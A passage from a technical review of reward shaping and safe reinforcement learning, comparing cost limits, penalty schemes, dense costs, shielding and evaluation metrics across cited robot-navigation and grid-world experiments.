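A cost limit compensates for the change in k. With d = 25, the limit allows about six crossings per episode at either scale, and the ideal λ rises from 0.088 to 0.136 to hold the robot to that number. But λ takes time to adjust. A robot that crosses a hazard on the way to every goal exceeds the limit by about 23 per episode. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.0001, it needs about 39 updates to reach 0.088 and about 60 to reach 0.136. The robot exceeds the limit throughout, so doubling k lengthens the unsafe period by about half, even if the policy responds immediately to each change in λ.

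In this example, more reward always means more goals, so shaping changes only the trade-off between reward and safety. In other cases, shaping can also change which safe policy is best, and a cost limit does not correct that. For example, with a cost limit of zero, the slow robot whose only safe route first led away from the goal would still do best on its training objective by standing still.

### Experiments with fixed penalties

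In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested penalties in two kinds of task. The agent either moves a ball to follow a target inside a bounded region or steers a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. Crossing a boundary ends the episode in both. The agent received a penalty whenever it came within a certain margin of the boundary, −1 with the ball and −1,000 with the spaceship. The researchers tried six margins in each of four tasks, with 10 random seeds for each.

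With every margin, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best margin varied by task, with no clear trend. Training with the penalty still worked better than training without it in the two ball tasks, but it worked worse in the two spaceship tasks and produced highly negative episodic returns there.

Dalal and colleagues chose each penalty to match the scale of the task reward, but the two tasks give that reward differently. The ball can receive up to 1 on every step, so the penalty for one step in the margin roughly cancels the reward for one step on the target. The spaceship receives 1,000 once, on arrival, so the penalties for two steps in the margin exceed the reward for the whole task. In the corridor task the walls are 1 apart, and the widest margin, 0.23 on each side, covers nearly half the space. A crash also ends the penalties, so a spaceship already drifting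 towards a wall may have received a smaller total penalty by crashing. Dalal and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they varied the width of the margin but not the size of the penalty, so their results do not show that every fixed penalty would fail in these tasks.

Their own method, a "safety layer", leaves the reward unchanged. Before each step, it replaces the agent's action with the nearest one that a simple learned model predicts to be safe. With this layer, the agent never violated a constraint in any of the four tasks. However, the model first needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and some of those could end in violations.

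Zhang and colleagues instead varied the size of the penalty, on a task where a cart balances a pole and a step is unsafe if the pole leans too far or turns too fast. They present the results as evidence that a fixed penalty makes it awkward to balance performance against safety. On the same task, an adaptive penalty reduced the share of unsafe steps from 12.9 per cent for an agent with no constraint to 0.03 per cent, while the average return fell only from 238 to 232. On a running task with a speed limit, though, the adaptive penalty left 27 per cent of steps unsafe (95 per cent confidence interval ±14 points).

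### Penalising only the excess

A fixed weight is easier to choose if it applies only to cost above the limit. The agent then maximises

J_r − κ × max(0, J_c − d)

In the two-policy example, once the agent chooses the bold policy more than 37.5 per cent of the time, each extra unit of cost adds 0.05 to the return but incurs a penalty of κ. Any κ above 0.05 therefore makes 37.5 per cent the best choice, so the designer only needs a large enough weight rather than the exact one an ordinary penalty requires.

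Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the predicted future cost from each state, using κ = 5 in all six of their tasks. On the running task, the learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of κ, but with the penalty alone, 5 per cent of steps were still unsafe. Adding a second stage, which corrects each action before the agent takes it, reduced this to 0.6 per cent but made choosing an action about five times slower.

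This kind of penalty starts abruptly at the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) smooths the transition by adding a bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off as the cost falls further, so the agent has little reason to be extremely cautious. A parameter α sets the maximum size of the bonus. In tests on two simulated running robots with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable return, while α = 0.1 gave higher returns but frequent violations.

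With the bonus, a large enough κ gives only approximately the same solution as the constrained problem, although Hazra and colleagues state that the solutions are the same. Just below the limit, reducing the cost by one unit increases the bonus by about κ and lowers the return by the ideal weight λ*. If κ is larger than λ*, the agent therefore benefits from reducing the cost until it is α × ln(κ/λ*) below the limit. In the two-policy example, with λ* = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the best average cost is about 24.65 for κ = 0.1 and about 22.7 for κ = 5, instead of 25. This error keeps the cost below the limit, but it makes the final policy depend on κ again.

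### Dense cost functions

A cost that is 1 inside a hazard and 0 everywhere else has the same weakness as a sparse reward, since the agent gets no signal until it is already in the hazard. He and colleagues found that neither CPO nor PPO with an adaptive penalty eliminated violations under this kind of cost, even with a limit of zero. They then tried a dense cost:

cost = max(0, last distance to the nearest hazard − present distance)

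CPO quickly reached zero violations, but this reduced its reward. PPO with an adaptive penalty came close to zero violations by the end of training and earned a satisfactory reward.

The formula suggests why the reward fell. A robot that starts 1.0 from a hazard and passes it at a distance of 0.5 incurs a cost of 0.5 without being in danger. Under a limit of zero, the robot must never move closer to the nearest hazard, but with eight hazards almost every useful route does so at some point. CPO ignores the reward whenever it cannot satisfy the limit, so a limit this strict can leave it only reducing cost. An adaptive penalty still weighs reward against cost, although with d = 0 the update rule can never lower λ.

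He et al. saw a similar contrast when they kept the original cost but set a negative limit, which no policy can satisfy. With a limit of −1, CPO eliminated violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO with an adaptive penalty behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

They also tested a signed version of the dense cost, which credits the robot for moving away from a hazard, but neither method reached zero violations with it. The undiscounted sum of this cost is the distance to the nearest hazard at the start minus the distance at the end, because everything in between cancels. This cancellation is why a difference of potentials is harmless when added to the reward. It is useless as the only measure of danger, however, because a robot that drives through a hazard and finishes as far from the nearest one as it began has a total cost of zero.

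A cost that counts only approaches to a hazard avoids this. It also does not produce the loops that a positive-only reward does, because each lap near the hazard adds cost, which the agent is trying to keep low. As a side effect, it makes the agent too cautious.

He and colleagues searched for an extra cost automatically instead of designing it by hand. They began with 50 small random neural networks that each calculated a cost from the robot's hazard sensors. They trained both learning methods with each network, kept the best tenth of the networks, altered these at random and repeated the process. The winning network adds a cost in a zone around each hazard, like a safety margin. When this was combined with the original cost, both methods reached zero violations in the Goal task, though they earned less reward than before. A hand-tuned margin could also eliminate violations, but the methods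 earned much less reward with it than with the network.

A limit of 25 unsafe steps can't be converted into a distance, so a designer who trains with a dense cost based on distance has to choose a new limit. When He and colleagues trained agents on modified costs, they still judged every agent by the original cost, which kept the results comparable.

### Multiplying the reward by a safety weight

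Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, combine reward and cost by multiplication. At each step their method adds the cost so far in the episode to a critic's prediction of the cost still to come. If this total is C and the limit is d, it multiplies the reward by

[1 − b^(C − d)] × b^d/(b^d − 1)

where b is a constant above 1. The weight is 1 when C is 0, reaches 0 at the limit and becomes negative beyond it. Zhang and Guo use b = 3 and d = 25, which keeps the weight close to 1 until C is almost at the limit. Because early cost predictions are unreliable, training starts with twice the intended limit and lowers it over the first 50 rounds.

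In six Safety Gym tasks, with three training runs each, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO with an adaptive penalty. But the paper's argument that the weight penalises unsafe behaviour assumes a positive reward. In the Goal task, a step of 0.01 towards the goal earns +0.01 and a step away earns −0.01. The formula changes these rewards as follows:

| Expected total cost C | Weight | Step towards the goal | Step away from the goal |
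|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.996 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| 24 | 0.67 | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 28 | −26 | −0.26 | +0.26 |

Once the robot exceeds the limit, it earns reward for driving away from the goal, whether or not this takes it out of a hazard. The good results suggest that this did little harm in these tasks, probably because a robot that has learned the task gets mostly positive rewards. If the reward were minus the distance to the goal, the same formula would fail badly, because the robot would earn more reward by exceeding the limit. A robot standing 1.5 from the goal would lose 1.5 per step while C was low and gain 3 per step once C reached 26.

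Multiplying the reward by the weight causes the problem. Zhang and Guo designed the weight to approximate a simpler rule, which keeps the reward while C is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with a large negative number. That rule works whether rewards are positive or negative, as does subtracting a penalty.

Multiplying the shaped reward by the weight also removes the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because the weight varies from step to step and the potentials no longer cancel. A designer can use both by applying the weight to the task reward alone and adding the shaping term afterwards. The discounted shaping terms then still sum to −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies depends only on the weighted task reward.

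## Measuring whether shaping speeds up learning

Designers usually add a shaping term to shorten training, but the invariance theorem does not cover learning speed. They have to test whether the term helps by training agents with and without it and comparing how quickly they learn.

### What a fair comparison needs

Agents trained with and without shaping should differ only in their reward, with the same learning method, settings, environment and amount of training. Bahrpeyma proposes a reporting standard that also includes equal tuning effort, since someone who tries twenty scales for the shaping term and one setting for the baseline may be measuring the effect of the extra tuning instead of the shaping. A claim that a method tolerates bad guidance should be tested with a deliberately misleading signal.

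The experimenter should then score every agent on the task reward alone, because failures can have higher undiscounted shaped totals than successes, as they did in the corridor.

A common measure of learning speed is the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over training. An agent that always fails during the first 40 per cent of training and always succeeds afterwards scores 0.6. A group of ten agents also scores 0.6 if six always succeed from the start and four never learn. Slow learning and failure to learn need different fixes, so the experimenter should also report the final success rate and the number of runs that never learned.

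Runs with identical settings can give very different results, because each run starts from different random weights and meets different random layouts. In the lava task below, the area for unshaped agents had a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs. The standard error of the average is about 0.18 for three runs and about 0.10 for ten. Two groups of ten must therefore differ by roughly 0.3 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

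If failures do harm, the experimenter must count them during training as well as at the end. An agent that needs half as many training steps but crashes three times as often per step has one and a half times as many crashes in total.

### A preregistered test on two grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's November 2026 study, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, meets most of these requirements. They preregistered their main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs. The study covers 160 PPO training runs, ten for each combination of reward, task and view.

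SimpleCrossing and LavaCrossing both use a 9 by 9 grid. The agent starts near one corner, the goal is near the opposite one, and a line with a single gap lies between them. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns close to 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it needs all 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 square of cells.

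Some agents received only this sparse reward. Others also received potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by the distance at the start. This distance was a straight line in one version and the shortest path around walls and lava in the other. A final group received the positive-only bonus, calculated from the straight-line potential.

The two potentials can give rewards of opposite sign when the agent has to make a detour. Suppose a vertical line of lava fills column 4 except for a gap in row 2. The goal is in column 7, row 7, and the agent is in column 3, row 6, so it must first walk four cells along the lava, away from the goal's row. With γ = 0.99, the first of these steps gets a shaping reward of −0.036 under the straight-line potential and +0.093 under the shortest-path potential.

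These are the results for LavaCrossing with the wider view. The early death rate is the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

| Reward | Area under success curve | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
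| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| Positive-only bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the difference between two rewards by pooling the 20 areas and going through all 184,756 ways of splitting them into two groups of ten. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one, corrected for the number of comparisons. The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 (p = 0.014). It beat the sparse reward by 0.27 (p = 0.0499), just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The narrower view gave a clearer result, with areas of 0.79 and 0.44 (p = 0.007).

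The straight-line potential scored 0.12 below the sparse reward, but the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from −0.39 to +0.16. The result is therefore consistent with either serious harm or a modest benefit.

The sparse agents' mistakes help explain the pattern. In the first 50,000 steps, 61 per cent of their episodes ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps they mostly avoided it, and when they failed, it was usually because they ran out of time. In 88 per cent of the timeouts at the end of training, the agent had not crossed the line, so its main difficulty was finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap, and with it only 6 per cent of episodes timed out before the crossing, compared with 23 per cent with the straight-line potential.

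The positive-only bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, but agents trained with it learned nothing in any of the 20 runs on the two tasks. In almost every test episode they went in loops, like the bicycle agent.

### Deaths during training

The positive-only agents had the lowest early death rate because they spent their episodes looping to collect the bonus, which kept most of them out of the lava. This did not make them safer in any useful sense, so a low death rate means little unless the success rate is also reported.

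Straight-line shaping more than doubled the early death rate with the wider view and raised it from 0.187 to 0.582 with the narrower view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because a negative potential rewards the agent for stepping into any terminal state, including lava.

In the example above, the reward for stepping into the lava is smaller under the straight-line potential (+0.49) than under the shortest-path potential (+1.08), so its size doesn't explain why the straight-line potential led to more deaths. A likelier explanation is that the straight-line potential draws the agent to the edge of the lava and then penalises it for walking along the edge to the gap. The study did not test this explanation, but it did try lowering the straight-line potential in cells next to lava. The death rate stayed high, at 0.563, and learning was no faster.

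Shortest-path shaping, the best potential for learning speed, also raised the early death rate from 0.187 to 0.430 with the narrower view. In a simulator these deaths wasted only time, but a designer training a physical robot might well prefer the slower agent.

The death rates come from exploratory analyses, not preregistered tests. They are also measured per episode, not per step. Episodes that end in lava tend to be short, so more of them fit into 500,000 steps, and the number of deaths may have differed by more than the rates did.

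### Runs that never learned

On SimpleCrossing with the narrower view, shaping made learning worse. The average area was 0.94 with the sparse reward and 0.82 with the straight-line potential (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential averaged only 0.65 because three of its ten runs scored zero. The other seven averaged about 0.93, almost the same as the sparse agents. Across all ten runs, the difference between the shortest-path potential and the sparse reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

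In the three failed runs, almost every training episode reached the time limit. The per-step bonus that a negative potential gives for being far from the goal was an obvious possible cause, since episodes that timed out in these runs received an undiscounted total of 2.5 to 2.8, while successful episodes received about 2.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, which turns the bonus into a small penalty.

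The shift changed the rewards as intended. In the runs that learned, timeouts now received −0.61 to −0.85 in undiscounted shaping, and successful episodes received −0.10 to −0.16. But two of the ten runs never learned, and after 500,000 steps five runs had a training success rate below 5 per cent, compared with three before the shift. The per-step bonus therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

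*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* suggests two other causes but tests neither. An agent with a narrow view may be unable to learn accurate value estimates, because the potential depends on a position it cannot see. The other possible cause is the program's reward normalisation, which rescales rewards by their running spread, so adding a shaping term also changes the effective size of the task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the shifted potential after seeing the failures, so this experiment is exploratory too.

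They also asked whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. Their preregistered measure was the number of steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal. All four comparisons were inconclusive. One interval ran from 17.7 steps fewer to 6.6 steps more, for a part of the route that is only 6 to 14 steps long.

The study covers two small grids and one PPO configuration, which was not tuned separately for each reward. Both potentials use information that the agent never sees, and the shortest-path potential requires a complete map. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not train an agent that received the shortest-path distance as an observation, so they cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of supplying it as reward. They cite similar evidence from drone navigation, where using a shortest-path distance, though not in potential-based shaping, raised the success rate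 at 9 metres per second from 0 to 43.75 per cent.

### Why an unchanged best policy says nothing about speed

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) distinguishes which policy is best from how quickly an agent learns it. In a task with three states and four possible policies, the best policy stayed the same in every test, with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward. These tests compared the policies directly, without training an agent, so they didn't measure learning speed. The theorem that shaping preserves the best policy would still hold if a potential made training a thousand times longer.

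The critic's role explains the speedup. The agent's updates depend on the difference between the critic's old estimate for a state and the better estimate available after the next step. In the first section's example, with estimates of 0.50 and 0.60 for two successive states and no task reward, this difference is 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094. Suppose both estimates are accurate.

Adding a potential of −0.4 in the first state and −0.3 in the second gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.103. An accurate critic subtracts the potential from each value, so both estimates become 0.90. The difference is then 0.103 + 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.094, the same as without shaping. If both critics start at zero instead, the difference is 0 without shaping and 0.103 with it.

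Shaping therefore changes the agent's updates mainly while the critic is still inaccurate. During that period, a potential that increases toward the goal helps the agent reach it sooner and gather useful experience, but a misleading potential may lead the agent to learn a poor policy that later updates are slow to correct.

### Reducing the number of states to explore

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves how much a good guess can speed up one kind of learning method. The paper starts from UCBVI, a method for tasks with a finite number of states and episodes of fixed length. UCBVI counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and adds an exploration bonus that shrinks as the count grows. The bonus makes the value estimates optimistic, so the agent keeps trying an action until the evidence rules it out.

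In their version, the designer also supplies a guess at the best achievable return from each state and a factor β. The true best return must never exceed β times the guess. The method lowers any value estimate above this ceiling and gives smaller exploration bonuses where the guesses are low.

Suppose the best achievable return from some state is 0.8. A step left leads towards the goal, and a step right leads to a state whose value is guessed to be 0.3. With β = 1.5, the ceiling on the right is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The agent's optimistic estimate for going left stays at 0.8 or above, so after enough tries it stops going right and never again visits the states it can reach only that way. With β = 3, the ceiling is 0.9, so the agent has to explore the right side as well.

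In the proof, the number of tries needed grows with one over the square of the gap between the two values, so a gap of 0.05 may need 49 times as many tries as a gap of 0.35.

The theorem puts an upper bound on regret, the total return the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. Ruling out half the states cuts this term by about 30 per cent, and ruling out 99 per cent cuts it to a tenth. The states ruled out add only a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

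Maze experiments supported this account. The benefit was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, because a good guess let it rule out the whole wrong side. The benefit was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. In an open grid, only very large errors in the guess did much harm, but in corridors with few routes to the goal, errors slowed learning considerably. The lava grid also has only one route across, and the straight-line potential is wrong along the approach to it.

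The bound does not apply to PPO, which uses neither counts nor ceilings. Gupta and colleagues also use the guess inside the learning method instead of adding it to the reward. Their result explains how guidance can reduce the exploration needed, but a designer cannot use it to predict how many training steps a particular potential will save.

### When the agent already finds the goal

Shaping can do little to reduce exploration if an unshaped agent finds the reward easily. On SimpleCrossing with the wider view, the area was 0.89 with the sparse reward and 0.90 and 0.88 with the two potentials. The crystal-alignment agent from the first section also reached the same final performance with a sparse reward, but took longer.

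*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* presents a mathematical model in which the learning signal shrinks exponentially when the agent's behaviour is far from the target, but learning is exponentially fast once it is close. A shaping term can therefore save a lot of time when the behaviour is far from the target, but very little once it is close.

*ARMS* (2026), which learns a shaping term for teams of agents, tested the term on a task with a dense reward and on versions that delivered the accumulated reward only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. The learned term gave no advantage with the original reward, but its advantage grew as rewards became less frequent. Bahrpeyma cautions that a task made sparse in this way may keep a smooth underlying structure that a learned term can exploit, so the result may not carry over to tasks that are naturally sparse.

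Shaping can still help in a task with a dense reward. *SLOPE* (2026) builds a potential from the agent's value estimates. On eight simulated movement tasks with dense rewards, it learned faster and reached higher final performance than the baselines. Its agent plans with a learned model of the environment, which may make such a potential more useful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite earlier work in which this kind of potential helped in some environments but slowed learning in others.

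### Potentials learned from images

A designer without a map may be able to learn a potential from pictures. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, June 2026) describes a system that does this by using a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, to judge which of two images is closer to the goal. The experiments used seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each method, and scored every agent on the sparse task reward.

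The system beat the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on two. On the button-pressing task, it led to faster learning than a hand-designed dense reward. Another method used the learned score directly as a reward, without the potential-based form. It did about as well as the system on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where errors in the model's answers created wrong incentives.

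The two tasks with only slight gains were opening a drawer and opening a door, where the model's answers were 48 and 49 per cent correct, no better than always choosing the same image. But accuracy does not predict the benefit across tasks. The button task had 59 per cent correct answers and improved greatly, while two kitchen tasks with 70 and 75 per cent improved more slowly and less reliably.

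Müller and Kudenko isolated the effect of accuracy by replacing the model on the door task with a program whose error rate they controlled, running each setting 20 times. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60 per cent accuracy and above. When most answers were wrong, early learning was slower. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents eventually did better than with the sparse reward, possibly because the misleading potential still made them explore more.

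These comparisons count environment steps but not the computing time spent comparing images. That is reasonable when robot time is scarce, but it may not be when simulation takes little compute. The experiments also didn't count unsafe events, so they do not show whether faster learning brought more of them.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) also uses an image-based potential, with PPO on eight robot-arm tasks. PPO solved some, such as closing a window, with the sparse reward alone. It solved most of the others only with a dense or shaped reward, and it failed at an assembly task with every reward. The paper's claim that the invariance guarantee does not apply, because an image shows only part of the state, is too cautious. The path-by-path proof does not require the potential to depend on the full state.

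### Dense rewards with and without a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared dense rewards with shielding, another aid to learning. A shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state or a dead end. To calculate the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The experiments used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

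In one experiment, Carr and colleagues trained agents with a dense reward based mostly on distance to the target, then scored them on the original sparse task. The dense reward sped up learning over the first 1,000 episodes, but final performance could be worse than with the sparse reward. They suggest that the dense reward encouraged risky exploration when there was no shield. They do not report violations separately for the dense reward, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the death counts from the lava grids. The dense reward was also not potential-based, so it may have changed which policy was best.

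The shield improved returns with both kinds of reward, partly because it keeps the agent alive long enough to find the goal. In a maze of traps, a random agent without the shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

Without a shield, a REINFORCE agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across the six tasks, while a shielded agent never broke it. Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training, compared with only 27 when they removed it gradually. The shielded agents had reached the goal often enough to keep behaving well without it, provided they had time to adjust.

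A shielded agent still needs guidance. In a task where the agent must escape a faster robot, a random agent reached the exit in 8 per cent of episodes with the shield and about 1 per cent without it. A shield and a shaping term therefore address different problems, and a potential-based term could guide a shielded agent towards the goal without rewarding it for entering a forbidden state.

### Extra terms that the task may not need

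Some added terms describe how the agent should move instead of where it should go. In stabilisation tasks, where a robot must reach a target position and stay there, designers often subtract a penalty for speed. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested whether this penalty is necessary. They trained PPO on seven simulated tasks with five seeds each, using a reward for position minus a weight times the squared speed. Success always required meeting a speed limit, whatever reward the agent had trained on.

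With the weight at zero, the agents succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of trials. They learned to brake without a penalty because overshooting the target lowers the position reward on later steps. But they needed to observe their own speed. Without that observation, a two-link pendulum stayed balanced for less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 7 seconds before.

Large penalties on speed severely impaired learning. At the highest weight, a robot arm held its target for 1.5 seconds instead of 14.9, and two of the pendulum systems failed completely. Rare moments of high speed produced very large negative returns, which the critic could not learn accurately. In one pendulum run with a weight of 1, the critic's average squared error was about 26 million, compared with 320 without the penalty. Capping the squared speed at 4 before applying the weight reduced the error to about 1,000, and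 the pendulum stayed balanced for 5.7 seconds instead of 0.02.

A small speed penalty did help when the reward specified only the position and orientation of the robot arm's hand. The arm has seven joints, so its elbow can move while its hand stays in place. Without the penalty, the arm reached its target but kept moving, and it met the limit on joint speed only 9 per cent of the time. A penalty weight of 0.001 raised this to 78 per cent. When the reward instead specified the position of every joint, the arm met the limit 76 per cent of the time without a speed penalty.

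## Judging reward and cost together when returns are negative

When reward and cost are measured separately, each agent has two scores, and a designer needs a way to compare agents using both. Several common ways of combining or rescaling the scores assume positive returns and can favour the more dangerous agent when returns are negative.

### A comparison with a cost limit of zero

In a comparison first posted in December 2025, Wagner and colleagues tested eleven safe learning methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. Five were navigation tasks at level 2, the most crowded level, and two required a simulated robot to move forward within a speed limit. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They set a cost limit of 0 for the ten existing methods because a positive limit would permit some unsafe events, and they wanted to model settings where any such event is a catastrophe.

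The paper's own method, SB-TRPO, builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is related to PPO and looks for the best policy within a fixed distance of the current one. For each update, SB-TRPO calculates one step that raises the return most and another that lowers the cost most. It then mixes them so that the update achieves at least a fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. Suppose the cost step would lower the predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 1. With β = 0.75, the value used for every task, the update has to lower the predicted cost by 1.5, so it consists of five-sixths of the cost step and one-sixth of the reward step.

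With a cost limit of 0, CPO can spend much of training on updates that only reduce cost. Setting β to 1 turns the idealised version of SB-TRPO into CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that when β is below 1 and the task has finitely many states, the idealised version reaches the lowest achievable cost and the highest return among policies with that cost. The version they trained only approximates the idealised one.

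These are some results for Point Goal, the Goal task with the simplest robot. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, RCPO adapts a penalty weight, and CUP improves the policy and then corrects it towards the cost limit. The last row is a calculation that was not part of the study.

| Method | Return | Cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 |
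| RCPO | 0.00 | 12 | 0.85 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 |
| Robot that never moves | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the robot does not start inside a hazard. CPO and C-TRPO are worse than doing nothing (the last row) on all three measures, although without that row they appear to trade reward for safety. Each new goal is worth about 2.2 if it appears 1.5 away, so SB-TRPO probably reached about one goal per episode and CUP about three. These are estimates, because the study does not report the number of goals.

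None of the eleven methods met the limit of 0 on this task. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to the sparse cost signal and to noise in the estimated updates, and recommend adding other safeguards at deployment.

### Why the cautious methods scored below zero

Wagner and colleagues show how CPO can get stuck in a task with very few states. The agent earns reward only if it moves from the first state to a second one, where one of its two actions risks a cost. The best policy moves to the second state and takes the safe action there. But as long as the agent might take the unsafe action, going to the second state less often also lowers the cost. They prove that CPO updates never raise the probability of going there, so an agent that starts with a 50 per cent chance of doing so can never earn more than half the best return.

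To see whether this happens in larger tasks, they measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that raises the return fastest. A small update raises the return if the angle is below 90 degrees and lowers it if the angle is above. On Car Circle, where a wheeled robot earns reward for driving in a circle, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more for CPO and C-TRPO, and mostly between 60 and 70 degrees for SB-TRPO.

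They did not publish angles or videos for Point Goal. The closest evidence is videos of Car Goal, the same task with a wheeled robot, in which robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO kept away from the area containing the goals and hazards. Their average returns were also negative, at −0.89 and −2.1 respectively. The Point robot probably retreated too, but the returns alone do not establish this, because a robot that starts 1.5 units from the goal and drives 3.9 units in a random direction also averages a return of about −2.5.

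In a second experiment, Wagner and colleagues tested the role of the cost limit by retraining four of the methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0. The table gives the safe reward, followed by the safety probability. The safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero.

| Method on Point Goal | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.2, 0.88 | 1.2, 0.66 |
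| CPO | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.69 |
| RCPO | −0.01, 0.85 | 1.0, 0.71 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.09, 0.79 | −0.18, 0.82 |

The shaping term was the same at both limits, so the strict limit explains much of the poor performance of C-TRPO and CPO. With the looser limit, C-TRPO and RCPO also came close to SB-TRPO, which had a safe reward of 1.6 and a safety probability of 0.68. Much of SB-TRPO's advantage over them on this task depends on the limit they were given. Wagner and colleagues reply that a designer cannot know a suitable limit in advance. On a swimming task with the same allowance of 15, all four methods broke the speed limit in at least 99 per cent of episodes.

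The study never removed the shaping term or changed its scale, so it does not show that shaping caused the retreat. Shaping more likely exposed the retreat than caused it, since the distance reward penalises a robot for driving away. Training the same methods with the distance scale k set to 0 and recording where the robot ends up would help settle the question.

Negative returns do not always come with caution. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five methods on the easier level 1 of Point Goal with a cost limit of 25. Three had negative average returns, and all three also exceeded the limit:

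| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | −1.57 | 27 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 43 |
| WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes | −5.09 | 42 |

The other two methods had returns of about 26 and costs of 57 and 65. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from three seeds with only ten test episodes each, but they show that an agent can drive away from the goal and still spend many steps in hazards.

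### How safe reward can favour a dangerous agent

Safe reward equals the safety probability multiplied by the average return of the safe episodes, so a higher safety probability raises the score when that average is positive and lowers it when it is negative. On Point Goal, 86 per cent of CPO's episodes were safe and returned about −1.5 on average, so its safe reward was −1.5 × 0.86, or about −1.3. An agent with the same returns would score −0.3 if only 20 per cent of its episodes were safe, and 0 if none were.

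On the swimming task, RCPO with a cost limit of 15 broke the speed limit in every episode and had a safe reward of 0. CPO with a cost limit of 0 was safe in 99 per cent of episodes and had a safe reward of −3.8. Ranking the two by safe reward would therefore put RCPO first.

The problem is worse in tasks where even good policies have negative returns. In Circle2D, a task built by Eckel and colleagues, an agent approaches a point inside a forbidden region. The best safe route returns about −11 to −12. On level 2, TRPO with an adaptive penalty went straight through the region and returned −4.23, with a cost of 9 against a limit of 5. SAC-LB, a method that discourages the agent from coming close to the limit, had no cost and returned −14.15. Judging from the published figures, the TRPO agent was unsafe in every episode, so its safe reward would be 0, which is higher than SAC-LB's −14.15.

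Wagner and colleagues guard against this with their rule for marking the best value on each task. A method's safe reward can be marked as best only if its safety probability is at least 50 per cent, and its safety probability can be marked as best only if its safe reward is positive. This rule excludes RCPO's zero on the swimming task, but it doesn't help a reader who sorts the whole table by safe reward or averages the column over tasks.

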